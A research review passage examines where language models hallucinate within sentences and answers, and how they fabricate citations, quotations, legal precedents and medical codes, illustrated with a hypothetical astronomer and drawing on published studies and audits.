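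There is some evidence that models make a mistake at one token and then continue it. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) studied answers that four older open models had written from supplied documents. The median wrong span was six to eight tokens long, depending on the model. The first wrong token in a span had higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct token nearly 80% of the time. For later tokens in the span, the rate was little better than chance. But Snel and Oh measured position within the wrong span, so their result does not show how far errors spread through a sentence.

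If errors at the end are mostly consequences of earlier ones, the risk of a fresh error should stay level throughout the sentence. Researchers could check this by looking only at sentences that are correct up to a given word and recording how often the next checkable detail is wrong. They could also label original errors separately from consequences. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a suitable rule for mathematical solutions, under which annotators mark a later step only if it adds an independent error. Another rule in the same rubric requires them to mark both errors when one causes the other, so anyone adapting the rubric would have to choose between the two. Under the first rule, "2000" would count as an error and "Sydney" would not.

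### Moving the year

Recounting existing labels cannot fully separate the explanations, because in ordinary English the new, checkable and late words are so often the same words. An experiment could pull them apart. Suppose that researchers have records for several thousand people like Kovel and ask a model about each of them, telling it which form of sentence to use:

- Plain: "Marta Kovel joined the Lisbon observatory in 1931."
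- Date first: "In 1931, Marta Kovel joined the Lisbon observatory."
- Cleft: "It was in 1931 that Marta Kovel joined the Lisbon observatory."

If the question is "When did Marta Kovel join the Lisbon observatory?", the year is the only detail the model has to supply. If the new-information explanation is right, the model should get the year wrong about equally often in all three forms. If the question is "Which observatory did Marta Kovel join in 1931?", the year should be safe in all three, and the risk should move to "Lisbon". If word class alone determined the risk, the year would be equally risky under both questions, which is hard to believe because the model can copy it from the second.

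An open question like "Who was Marta Kovel?" would test whether earlier errors cause later ones, because the model has to supply several details. If they do, a year at the start of a sentence should be wrong less often than a year at the end, because no mistake comes before it. Words that follow a wrong year should also be wrong more often than words that follow a correct one.

Comparing the cleft with the date-first version separates the effect of focus from that of position, because the year comes early in both. The cleft makes the year the focus and presents the rest as already known, whereas "In 1931," usually just sets the scene. If the year is wrong more often in the cleft, focus itself accounts for some of the risk. If the rates are the same, the risk probably comes from the model having to supply the year, however it presents it.

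A passive can move the number to the start of the sentence, as the other versions move the year. For example, "Marta Kovel catalogued 412 variable stars" becomes "412 variable stars were catalogued by Marta Kovel". A higher error rate in this version could come from the passive itself rather than the number's position. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested generalisation with the invented verb "blorked" and found that models were less accurate on passive sentences than on active ones, while people showed no reliable difference. The experiment on position therefore also needs passives that leave the risky detail in place, such as "Marta Kovel was hired by the Lisbon observatory in 1931".

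Moving a detail earlier in a sentence also leaves the model with less text to work from when it writes that detail. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) reports that models asked to answer before giving their reasoning sometimes got questions wrong that they got right when they reasoned first. Something similar might happen when a sentence gives a year before naming the event. Asking about the year directly would reduce the problem, because the question already names the event.

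It can also be unclear which word is wrong. Suppose that Kovel joined the Porto observatory in 1931 and the Lisbon observatory in 1935. "Kovel joined the Lisbon observatory in 1931" and "In 1931, Kovel joined the Lisbon observatory" are false for the same reason. But an annotator might well mark "1931" in the first and "Lisbon" in the second, because readers tend to accept the first detail and check the next one against it. That habit would make the measured error rate rise towards the end of a sentence even if the model's mistakes had nothing to do with position. Asking the model about one detail at a time avoids this, because the question supplies the others.

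No study seems to have run this experiment on facts in generated text. In the closest one, *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) tested political opinions. They rewrote 239 policy statements, where the grammar allowed, as passives, as two kinds of cleft and with a noun in place of the verb ("make a request for" instead of "request"). Four small open models then rated their agreement with each version from 1 to 7. For the smaller of two Gemma models from Google, rewriting that kept the meaning typically shifted the rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 points for asking the same question again. The larger Gemma model's ratings shifted somewhat less. Sentence form can therefore change how a model responds to the same content, but these models were reading the sentences, not writing them, and the ratings had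 no correct answer.

*Dissecting Paraphrases* (2024) tested the recall of facts, though in older models. It compared prompts that asked for the same fact but added background information either in a clause or as an appositive, a noun phrase placed beside another noun. RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, recalled 62% of the facts with one set of appositive prompts, a decrease of 24% from the clausal version. The grammar of the text before a fact can therefore affect whether a model retrieves it, so an experiment that moves the year within a sentence would have to keep the rest of the sentence as similar as possible.

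### Languages that put new information elsewhere

Testing other languages would avoid the need for unusual English sentences. Japanese and Turkish normally put the verb last, and the focus often comes just before it. The short Kovel sentence would have the order "Marta Kovel 1931-in Lisbon observatory-to joined". If new information or word class causes the rise, the risk should peak before the final verb and then drop, but if errors accumulate through the sentence, the risk should also be high at the verb.

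Hungarian puts the focus immediately before the verb, even when other words follow the verb. A Hungarian answer to "When did Kovel join the Lisbon observatory?" would be, word for word, "Marta Kovel 1931-in joined the Lisbon observatory-to". The new information is in the middle and the given information is at the end, whereas English usually puts new information last. A study of such answers could therefore show whether late position itself raises the risk of fabrication.

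Japanese can also mark focus with particles such as *mo* ("also") and *shika* ("only"), which would let researchers change the focus of a sentence without changing its word order. But *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (Mikami and Yanaka, 2026) found that models struggled with what these particles presuppose and often gave wrong answers with high confidence. The study tested whether models could draw the right inferences from a sentence, and a model that misreads a particle may also misuse it when writing.

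Counting the last six words would not give comparable results across these languages. Turkish expresses "in 1931" as one word, so six Turkish words usually contain more information than six English ones. Japanese has no spaces between words, so the count would depend on the software that divides the text. Measuring position in phrases, or as a percentage of the sentence, would be fairer.

Some of the necessary data already exist. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) introduces PsiloQA, a dataset that marks wrong spans in 14 languages. It has nearly 23,000 samples in English, between 5,000 and 7,000 each in Hindi and Czech, about 3,700 in Farsi and at least 2,000 in Basque. Hindi, Farsi and Basque normally put the verb last, and Basque, like Hungarian, puts the focus directly before the verb. Firbas held that given-before-new order is stronger in Czech than in English, so if new information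 causes the rise in risk, the rise should be steeper in Czech. Mu-SHROOM covers the same languages, but with only 100 to 154 test answers in each.

Two other collections, *HalluVerse25* (2025) and *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), include Turkish but would not help, because they contain errors that language models were told to insert into correct text. The positions of those errors don't show where models make mistakes unprompted.

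Question-answering data have an advantage over biographies because the question shows what the model could copy. An Italian question in Mu-SHROOM asks who dubbed the actress Catherine McCormack in the film *Il sarto di Panama*. The model's answer names Elisa Di Stefano and then repeats the film's title, so the only detail it had to supply comes before the copied text. Researchers could compare answers like this one with answers that end in the supplied detail, as the one about Cape Verde does. If the risk comes from supplying new information, the errors should appear before the copied ending in the first group and at the end in the second.

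## Do errors fall on the main statement or on the supporting detail?

If a model errs mostly where it has to supply information, a detail's position in the sentence may matter less than its function. "In 1931" can open or close the Kovel sentence, and either way it adds a time to the statement that Kovel joined an observatory. If models mainly fabricate such additions, a reader could trust the gist of an answer and check only the supporting details, but this would be dangerous if the gist is wrong just as often.

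Supporting detail can be a phrase within a clause ("in 1931"), a clause within a sentence ("who trained under a Trieste clockmaker") or a whole sentence that elaborates on another. Nearly all the evidence comes from summaries, so the error labels mostly show whether the source text supports a detail, not whether the detail is true.

### Sorting errors by role

Several recent studies reuse an error scheme called FRANK. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) based the scheme on frame semantics, which describes an event as a predicate, usually a verb, with its participants. For example, joining requires somebody who joins and something to join. The time, place and manner are circumstances, which a speaker can leave out.

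Suppose that the Kovel sentence is the source and a model has to summarise it. The scheme would sort the model's errors like this:

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Predicate | Kovel *left* the Lisbon observatory in 1931. |
| Participant, or an attribute of one | Kovel joined the *Porto* observatory in 1931. |
| Circumstance | Kovel joined the Lisbon observatory in *1913*. |
| Back-reference | Kovel trained under a clockmaker. *He* joined the Lisbon observatory. |
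| Link between statements | Kovel catalogued 412 stars *and then* joined the observatory. |
| Not in the source | Kovel won a medal for her catalogue. |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything. |

Pagnoni and colleagues had three people label each sentence of 2,250 summaries that models of the time wrote for 500 news articles. They found at least one error in 60% of the summaries. In the half of the collection where summaries ran to about three sentences, two of the better models, BERTSum and BART, had errors in 23% and 27% of their summaries, compared with 62% for an earlier system. The better models made fewer errors inside single statements (the first three rows of the table), and wrong back-references and links made up a larger share of the errors that remained.

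A larger share of errors between statements does not necessarily mean more of them. If a system makes 40 errors inside statements and 10 between them, and its successor makes 10 of each, the share between statements rises from 20% to 50% while the number stays at 10. The finding is also dated, since these models are more than five years old and much weaker than current ones.

The labels for the kind of error are less reliable than the labels for whether a sentence has an error. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the three annotators' agreement on whether a sentence was factual was 0.58. Their agreement on the kind of error was 0.39, even for sentences that all three considered wrong.

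*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent models on a related distinction, between a text's themes and its details. It sorted the key facts of 16 novels into central themes, subtopics and specific facts. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then answered questions about the books and did worst on the specific facts. But the study's measure of comprehension covers both recalling a fact and stating it correctly, so a model could do poorly by omitting details without fabricating any. A specific fact can also be the main statement of its sentence. GPT-4o judged each answer against a passage of about 4,000 tokens, so it could count a correct detail from another chapter as unsupported.

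Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, give a more recent count by FRANK's roles. They analysed 3,138 sentences that other researchers had labelled, from 293 model-written summaries of scientific papers and government reports. Of the 320 labelled errors, 117 are in participants and 13 in circumstances.

This nine-to-one ratio doesn't show whether participants in the main statement are riskier than circumstances. The scheme counts attributes with the participants they describe, so "Trieste" and "412" belong to participants, and "in 1931" is the only circumstance in the Kovel sentence. The sentence has at least six other checkable details, including Kovel's name, the clockmaker, Trieste, the Lisbon observatory, the number and the kind of star. If every detail were equally risky, participant errors would be about six times as common as circumstance errors in a sentence like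 this. An invented date can also be classed as "not in the source" instead of as a circumstance error, and that class holds 48 of the 320 errors. To compare the risks, researchers would have to count the correct participants and circumstances too.

### Right event, wrong place

A method called QASemConsistency makes that count possible. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, turn each sentence into short questions and answers, one for each participant or circumstance of each predicate. For "joined", the Kovel sentence gives:

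- Who joined something? Marta Kovel.
- What did someone join? The Lisbon observatory.
- When did someone join something? In 1931.

If only the year is wrong, the first two pairs are supported and the third is not. A single label on the whole claim could not show which part was wrong.

The procedure has three steps:

1. A parser finds the verbs, and the nouns that describe events (such as "death"), and writes the pairs.
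2. Annotators check whether the source mentions or implies each answer. If it doesn't, every pair with that answer counts as unsupported.
3. They check the remaining pairs against the source one at a time.

In the main example, a model summarised a news story about an injured paraglider. The story supports the claim that someone fell, since rescuers airlifted the paraglider with a serious leg injury. But the summary put the fall in the Annalong Valley, where the rescue team had been training. The paraglider had fallen at Slieve Gullion, about 30 miles away. The story therefore does not support the question-answer pair "Where did someone fall? In the Annalong Valley in County ..."

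The model got the event right but the circumstance wrong, which looks like the pattern that would let readers trust the gist. The error is also one of copying, since the article contained both places and the model attached the wrong one to the fall.

Cattan and colleagues collected labels for 3,098 pairs from news summaries, biographies and AI search engine answers. Of all predicates, including those with no errors, 27% had some pairs that were supported and some that were not. To calculate how often a predicate with an error is still partly supported, one would also need the share of predicates with no supported pairs. If that share were 15%, for example, the answer would be 27 out of 42, or 64%.

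The wrong part of a mixed predicate can also be central to the event rather than a detail. If the model had named the right observatory and year but the wrong astronomer, "who" would fail while "what" and "when" passed. The main results do not separate the pairs by question word, so they don't show whether "when" and "where" fail more often than "who" and "what". The data are public and each pair begins with its question word, so anyone could calculate an error rate for each role, which FRANK's counts do not allow.

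One example summary is wrong in its main statement, its relative clause and the reason it gives. It reports that an inquest on "a man who died of measles" had already opened, after an examination failed to establish how he caught the disease. According to the article, the inquest had yet to open, and the examination had failed to establish whether measles killed him. Even so, 7 of the summary's 12 question-answer pairs are supported, such as "Who died? A man". When the researchers split the same sentence into claims, only one of the five was supported.

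Earlier counts may have missed some errors in circumstances. Annotators had already checked the 74 news summaries and marked individual words as wrong. They marked nothing in 10 summaries where the new method found unsupported pairs, but on inspection 7 of the 10 did contain an error. One summary stated that the US had suspended talks with Russia that were meant "to try to broker" an end to hostilities in Syria. In the article, the purpose of the talks was to sustain an existing cessation. The summary reported the suspension correctly but gave the wrong purpose, an error that somebody looking for wrong words could easily miss.

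### Main clauses and supporting clauses

Zhong and Litman studied larger pieces of supporting detail using rhetorical structure theory, which describes how the parts of a text relate to one another. A program divides the text into roughly clause-length units and joins them into a tree. When one unit supports another, it is called the satellite, and the more important unit it supports is called the nucleus. Some relations, such as a list, join two nuclei.

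In the Kovel sentence, "who trained under a Trieste clockmaker" would be a satellite, and the clauses with "joined" and "catalogued" would be nuclei. The year is part of the "joined" clause, so a wrong year would count as a nucleus error even though the year is only a circumstance. A whole sentence can also be a satellite, for example if the next sentence were "She had applied twice before."

Zhong and Litman report that errors are more common in sentences with several clauses. The table shows their count for each kind of error and the share that were in single-clause sentences.

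| Kind of error | Number | Share in single-clause sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 117 | 10% |
| Grammar | 83 | 28% |
| Not in the source | 48 | 13% |
| Link between statements | 35 | 23% |
| Predicate | 15 | 13% |
| Circumstance | 13 | 8% |
| Back-reference | 9 | 0% |
| None (correct sentences) | about 2,800 | 23% |

Longer sentences may contain errors more often simply because they have more clauses that could be wrong. In a rough estimate from the table, which leaves out the garbled sentences and assumes one error per faulty sentence, about 4.3% of single-clause sentences contain an error, compared with 8.7% of the others. If each clause independently had a 4.3% chance of containing an error, 8.4% of two-clause sentences and 12.4% of three-clause sentences would contain one. The number of clauses is therefore enough to explain the difference, and these figures don't suggest that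 a clause is riskier in a complex sentence.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, reports that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, and that detecting wrong answers by length alone often worked as well as more sophisticated methods. Longer answers contain more statements that could be false, but a model may also write more on questions it can't answer correctly.

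Zhong and Litman also found that 62% of the single-clause sentences with errors were satellites. They do not give the share of satellites among correct single-clause sentences, so this figure has no baseline. In a summary where most sentences elaborate on the first, the share among correct sentences could also be 62% or higher. The sample is also small. The table implies about 52 single-clause sentences with errors, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the true share could be close to half.

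Their comparison of central and peripheral sentences is better evidence because it includes correct sentences. Each sentence is scored by how close its most important clause is to the top of the tree. Sentences with errors scored lower on average, and the difference was much too large to be chance if the sentences were independent. Garbled sentences contributed to the difference, but it also held for participant errors, link errors and material not in the source. Having more clauses should raise a sentence's score, since only the highest clause counts. Faulty sentences have more clauses and still scored lower, which makes the result more convincing. The peripheral sentences in these summaries were therefore probably more likely to contain errors, but they may also come later in a summary, and that might be the real cause.

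Zhong and Litman's smaller analysis of short news summaries points partly the other way. Of 31 errors that distorted the source, 18 were in satellites, typically ones that attribute a statement to someone. Errors that added something new, which are closer to fabrication, were mostly in nuclei, but there were only about 30 of them. The analysis again gives no count of correct clauses for comparison.

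Central details can also be risky because a model may correct errors in the source instead of reporting them. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced names in Wikipedia texts with false ones, which might make Confucius an American philosopher, and asked models to summarise the result. The models sometimes restored the true name, making the summary factually correct but unfaithful to its source. GPT-4o did this for 11.8% of the altered names in the first quarter of a text, 2.4% in the middle half and 1.0% in the last quarter. The rate was highest for names central to the text's theme.

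Much of this pattern could come from what the summaries left out. A model can only restore a name that it mentions, and the rates appear to include names missing from the summary. Li and colleagues also took the central names from a model-written summary, so other summaries were likely to mention them too. A fairer comparison would divide the number of restored names by the number that the summary kept in some form.

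### Early or late in the whole answer

Errors might also become more common later in an answer, wherever they fall in each sentence. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) cut model-written summaries into five equal parts and split each part into claims. A separate model scored each claim from 0 to 1 for how well the source supported it. The table gives the average scores for long summaries of Wikipedia text of about 7,000 tokens.

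| | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summarising in pieces | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Llama's score falls at the end, and GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar decline. Mistral's score does not fall, and with some other source lengths its first fifth was the worst, so writing at length doesn't necessarily cause the decline. The decline isn't simply how summaries work either, because the scores of human-written news summaries dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end. In the third row, Llama summarised the source in separate pieces and then merged the results, which removed most of the decline.

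Yang and colleagues suggest that, late in a long summary, a model attends more to its own earlier text than to the source. Attention shifted this way in Llama but not in Mistral. The evidence is a correlation across a handful of small models, and the scores come from an automatic judge rather than from people marking errors.

*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) tests more directly whether length is the cause, using image descriptions. In one condition, the model described a crop covering about a third of the picture. In the other, the prompt already contained two sentences describing the picture and asked for further details. Both changes made errors appear earlier in the description. One explanation is that a model starts with what is easy to see and begins to invent when that runs out. A smaller picture has less to describe, and a prompt that already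 covers the obvious things leaves only the harder ones. The same could happen in a biography of Kovel if the model knows about her star catalogue but has to guess at her later awards.

Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in image reasoning. In *Entropogram-Guided Visual Realignment Decoding*, they recorded where the wrong passages began and ended in 270 step-by-step answers to questions about pictures. The passages were concentrated in the first 20% of the text.

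The difference in task may explain this. A model that reasons about a picture usually states what it sees before drawing conclusions, so a misreading comes early. A summary or description has no set order, and its later sentences can cover anything the model has not yet mentioned. The marked passages were also typically 50 to 70 tokens long, compared with a few tokens in most word-level studies, so the labels mark stretches of faulty reasoning rather than single false details. And if the 20% refers to the researchers' 512-token limit, it covers about 100 tokens, which could be most of a short answer.

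The study tested only three small open models on a different task, so it doesn't overturn the evidence from summaries. But it counts against a general rule that the end of an answer is the part to check. Early mistakes also do more harm when later steps in an answer build on the first ones.

### When no single word is wrong

Suppose that Kovel joined the Lisbon observatory in 1931 because a friend recommended her, and catalogued 412 variable stars over the next twenty years. If a model writes "Kovel joined the Lisbon observatory in 1931 because she had catalogued 412 variable stars," the person, place, year and number are correct, but the connection between them is false. Pagnoni and colleagues give an example of events in the wrong order, in which scientists complete successful human trials of a vaccine and then sequence the DNA of the virus. Both steps are real, but the sequencing came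 first.

Such relational errors are a problem for the conjecture that copied material is safe. Even if a user supplied every name and number in the sentence about Kovel and the model copied them all correctly, the statement could still be false. The paraglider summary had this kind of error, although both places and the fall were real. The conjecture can hold only if "new" applies to relations as well as to words. In Gundel's terms, the stars may be referentially given because the user has mentioned them, but still be relationally new as the reason for Kovel's appointment. The error was in the "because", which the model had to supply.

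It is hard to tell how common relational errors are, because error schemes spread them across different classes, and even full counts for every class would not give a total. In Zhong and Litman's data, 35 of the 237 non-grammatical errors (15%) are in links between statements. But FRANK classifies a swap of roles, such as "a Trieste clockmaker trained under Kovel", as a participant error. In the Arabic corpus of Bekhouche and colleagues, a wrong order of events is a date error, a wrong spatial relation is a place error, and a wrong cause has its own class.

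Word-level labels are also hard to assign when the error is in the causal link. An annotator could mark "because", the clause after it or the whole sentence, so annotators are likely to disagree more than usual about where the error ends. If most of them mark the clause, its nouns and numbers will count as wrong even though each is correct.

Models also have trouble identifying link errors. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) planted errors of the types defined in FRANK in accurate summaries and asked models to name the type. They created link errors by reversing a causal or temporal relation without changing the events. Given the source text, six leading models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correctly named 64% to 86% of predicate errors and 57% to 76% of participant errors, but only 0% to 27% of link errors.

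The scores for link errors rise in steps of 3.3 points, which suggests that there were only about 30 such errors. A model could also recognize a false sentence but choose the wrong label, so the low scores do not mean that the models accepted nearly all the reversed relations. Still, software that checks only names, dates and numbers would not detect a reversed relation.

Splitting the text more finely doesn't solve the problem either. Cattan and colleagues note that their method misses links between statements. In their example, a man arrives late after missing a train in one sentence, and misses the train after arriving late in the other. Both sentences yield the same questions and answers, so a checker who approves every question-answer pair would approve both, even though one reverses the other's cause and effect.

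## How are citations, quotations and identifiers fabricated?

A citation links a statement to a source, and the link can be false even if everything else is right. Suppose that Kovel published her star catalogue and that a model cites it like this:

*Kovel, M. (1938). A catalogue of 412 variable stars. Annals of the Lisbon Observatory, 7, 15–62.*

The reference has slots for the author, year, title, journal, volume and pages. Many references add an identifier such as a DOI, a permanent code for one publication. There are three ways for a reference to fail:

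| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Kovel never published a catalogue. |
| The source exists, but a slot is wrong | The catalogue came out in 1939. |
| The source exists, but does not support the statement | The model cites the catalogue to show that Kovel discovered all 412 stars, but other astronomers had discovered most of them. |

*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of legal AI systems, gives similar examples from a civil code with 1,260 articles. A model can cite "Article 1300", which does not exist. It can also cite Article 1062 on joint marital debts, when that article covers joint marital property, or name the right article but the wrong paragraph.

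References are easy to invent because their format is regular and their content is arbitrary. In an author-year citation, a year always follows the author's name, but nothing in the title shows whether it should be 1938 or 1939, and a model that never learned the year can still write a plausible one. The regular format also makes it easy to check whether a source exists. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* that a DOI either leads to the right paper or it doesn't. Checking whether the paper supports the statement is harder, because somebody has to read it.

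### How often the source does not exist

The best-known figures are outdated. They come from an early study, recounted by Naser (2026) in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, in which 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% from GPT-4 were invented. Naser asked ten newer models for references in four academic fields and looked up the 69,557 results in three databases. The share with no match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the unmatched references were real, since a second check of 75 found 8 that existed.

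When Naser asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Every model invented more references when the prompt asked for recent work than when it asked for foundational work. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the rates for recent work (74.1%) and foundational work (55.0%) are both higher than the 42% average implied by the overall totals.

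The broadest recent audit is *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, by Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models released from March 2023 to May 2026 to supply the reference and an identifier without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes, and only 14.9% were right in every detail they checked. For the five models released in 2026, these two figures were 35.3% and 31.8%.

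Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often, in 10.2% of cases, but it declined to answer in 52.1%. It invented 21.3% of the references it did give. The passages may also have been unusually hard, since 50 of the 69 had contained an invented reference when published.

Legal drafting produces much lower rates. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist, or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page number to another. The rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

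The difference in task probably explains part of the gap between law and biomedicine. A model drafting a brief can choose which cases to cite, and GPT-3.5 mostly chose famous ones. A model filling in a missing citation in a biomedical passage has to find a paper for a statement someone else wrote. Models also seem to invent fewer references on familiar topics. *New sources of inaccuracy* mentions a 2025 study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references on scientific topics with a broad, established consensus.

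### Which slots are wrong when the source is real

Topaz and colleagues checked the details of the 7,581 references that named a real paper and gave an identifier leading to it. The journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in 51.7%. The model typically gave the correct first author and invented the others.

The models were most accurate on these references. Another 2,948 named a real paper without a working identifier, and their journals and years were right only about two-thirds of the time. Across both groups, the journal was right about 89% of the time and the year about 87%.

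This reverses the pattern in HalluEntity, where numbers were riskier than people's names. The reason is probably that a model writing a reference has to supply every author and cannot copy a name from the prompt. The scoring also makes author lists look worse, because one wrong name makes the whole list wrong. If each of six names had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole list would be right only 53% of the time.

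Rao and Callison-Burch gave three models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the full reference as structured data. The first author's surname, which the models could copy from the prompt, was right in 90.7% of the 2,793 references. All the surnames were right in 79.6%. This fits the conjecture that copied material is safer, but most of the difference comes from shortened author lists and variant spellings. Only about 4% of the references had the right first author but extra or substantially different names after it.

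Accuracy depended heavily on whether the paper was well known. The table compares highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022 with papers from 2025 and 2026.

| Slot | Correct, well-known papers | Correct, recent papers |
|---|---|---|
| First author's surname (in the prompt) | 97% | 80% |
| Year | 99% | 67% |
| Journal or conference | 97% | 67% |
| DOI | 90% | 52% |
| Pages | 93% | 41% |

A slot can be incorrect without being fabricated. Across all papers, 10.1% of slots were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.0% came from another real source and 1.8% were fabricated. Page numbers were fabricated most often, at 4.5%.

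When a citation had the wrong author or year, the journal and DOI were usually wrong too, which suggests that the model had substituted another paper's record. One mistake can then produce several wrong details, as with Sydney and the 2000 Olympics.

### Invented references in published papers

Many invented references get past authors and reviewers. An audit in *The Lancet*, also led by Topaz, flagged 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of the 2.47 million open-access biomedical papers it covered, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with such a reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

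*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) gives a much larger number, a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Yin's audit covered a similar number of papers but included three preprint sites, which post papers before peer review. The *Lancet* audit also left out references without an identifier from PubMed, the main biomedical index, according to Practical Neurology. A paper that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so this rule probably excluded most invented references. The *Lancet* audit could still catch some, including those that carry an unrelated paper's identifier.

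Invented citations often include a real identifier or link from another paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 invented citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. All 100 were wrong in more than one way, and 29 had a working identifier or link that led to a different paper. A reader who checked only whether the link worked would miss these 29. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found invented references in about 300 papers at the ACL conferences, the main meetings for research on language technology.

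Errors in an audit can also make real references look fabricated. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined an earlier audit of AI survey papers and found that its result did not hold. Software that reads references from PDF files can lose spaces and break an identifier, making it look invented. An invented reference also does not prove that a model wrote it, since the *Lancet* audit could not rule out paper mills or deliberate fraud as causes.

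The Decoder reports that arXiv, the largest preprint site in physics and computer science, has introduced sanctions for AI-related errors. The *Lancet* letter calls on journals to check references automatically when authors submit a paper.

### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the fullest database of invented legal citations. It covers cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). By late November 2026 it held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

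The number of new cases is now falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. These 1,390 cases make up about 60% of the database. Langham (2026) reports in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* that people without a lawyer accounted for 405 of the 668 cases recorded in the United States by late July, and lawyers for 256.

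Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline. The experiment by Liu and colleagues only partly supports this, because GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented more citations than GPT-4o had in mid-2024. If Charlotin is right, the improvement must come from models released after GPT-5.1 or from tools that look up cases.

Published summaries of the database rank kinds of error but do not give totals for them. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) ranks invented citations first and lists misrepresented precedents and false quotations among the other frequent kinds. This ranking reflects which errors courts notice as well as which ones models make. An opponent can show in minutes that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to show that it was misrepresented.

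One filing often contains several kinds of error. The appeal papers in the New York case LeTennier had 23 fake citations and many misrepresentations, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. The lawyer told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate, and the court imposed a $5,000 sanction for the invented material.

### Quotations

A quotation is false if its wording differs from the source, even when the meaning is the same. A model can replace "falls within" with "resides within" in ordinary prose without making an error, but the same change makes a quotation false. Prepositions and articles, which are rarely wrong elsewhere, can therefore be checked in a quotation just as names and dates can. For this reason, we can learn little about quotations from HalluEntity's ranking of word classes.

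A false quotation can alter real words or invent the whole passage. Liu and colleagues describe a filing that included a supposed quotation from the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Chambers v. NASCO* about the power of courts to "police themselves" and punish bad-faith conduct. The case is real and well known, but the opinion does not contain the quoted sentence.

A brief can still misrepresent a case after the quotation marks are removed. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer revised a brief with an AI tool without checking its citations, then filed a corrected version after the other side objected. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the correction removed the quotation marks from the misquotations but kept the false descriptions of what the cases said.

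The speaker of a quotation can be invented too. A June 2026 post on Techdirt's *hallucinations* page lists five nonexistent people whom one news site had quoted as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The organisation is real, and its name was the only part of these attributions that a reader could easily recognise.

### Medical codes

Codes are the purest case of a regular format with arbitrary content. SNOMED CT is a standard catalogue that gives every medical concept a number, so hospitals can record the same condition in the same way. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assign these codes to phrases in hospital discharge notes.

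When the models had no access to the catalogue, 11% to 19% of the codes they wrote did not exist in it. Counting each distinct code only once raises the range to 19% to 55%, because the models rarely repeated an invented code many times.

The models invented the most codes for very short abbreviations, many of them for blood tests that appear routinely in hospital notes, such as MCV (the average size of red blood cells) and RDW (how much their size varies). Born and colleagues found no significant link between how often a phrase occurred and how often its code was invented, and only a very weak link with how common the medical concept was. Among the phrases the researchers marked for the models, the 100 with the most invented codes all had a valid code, so the models were not inventing codes because none was available.

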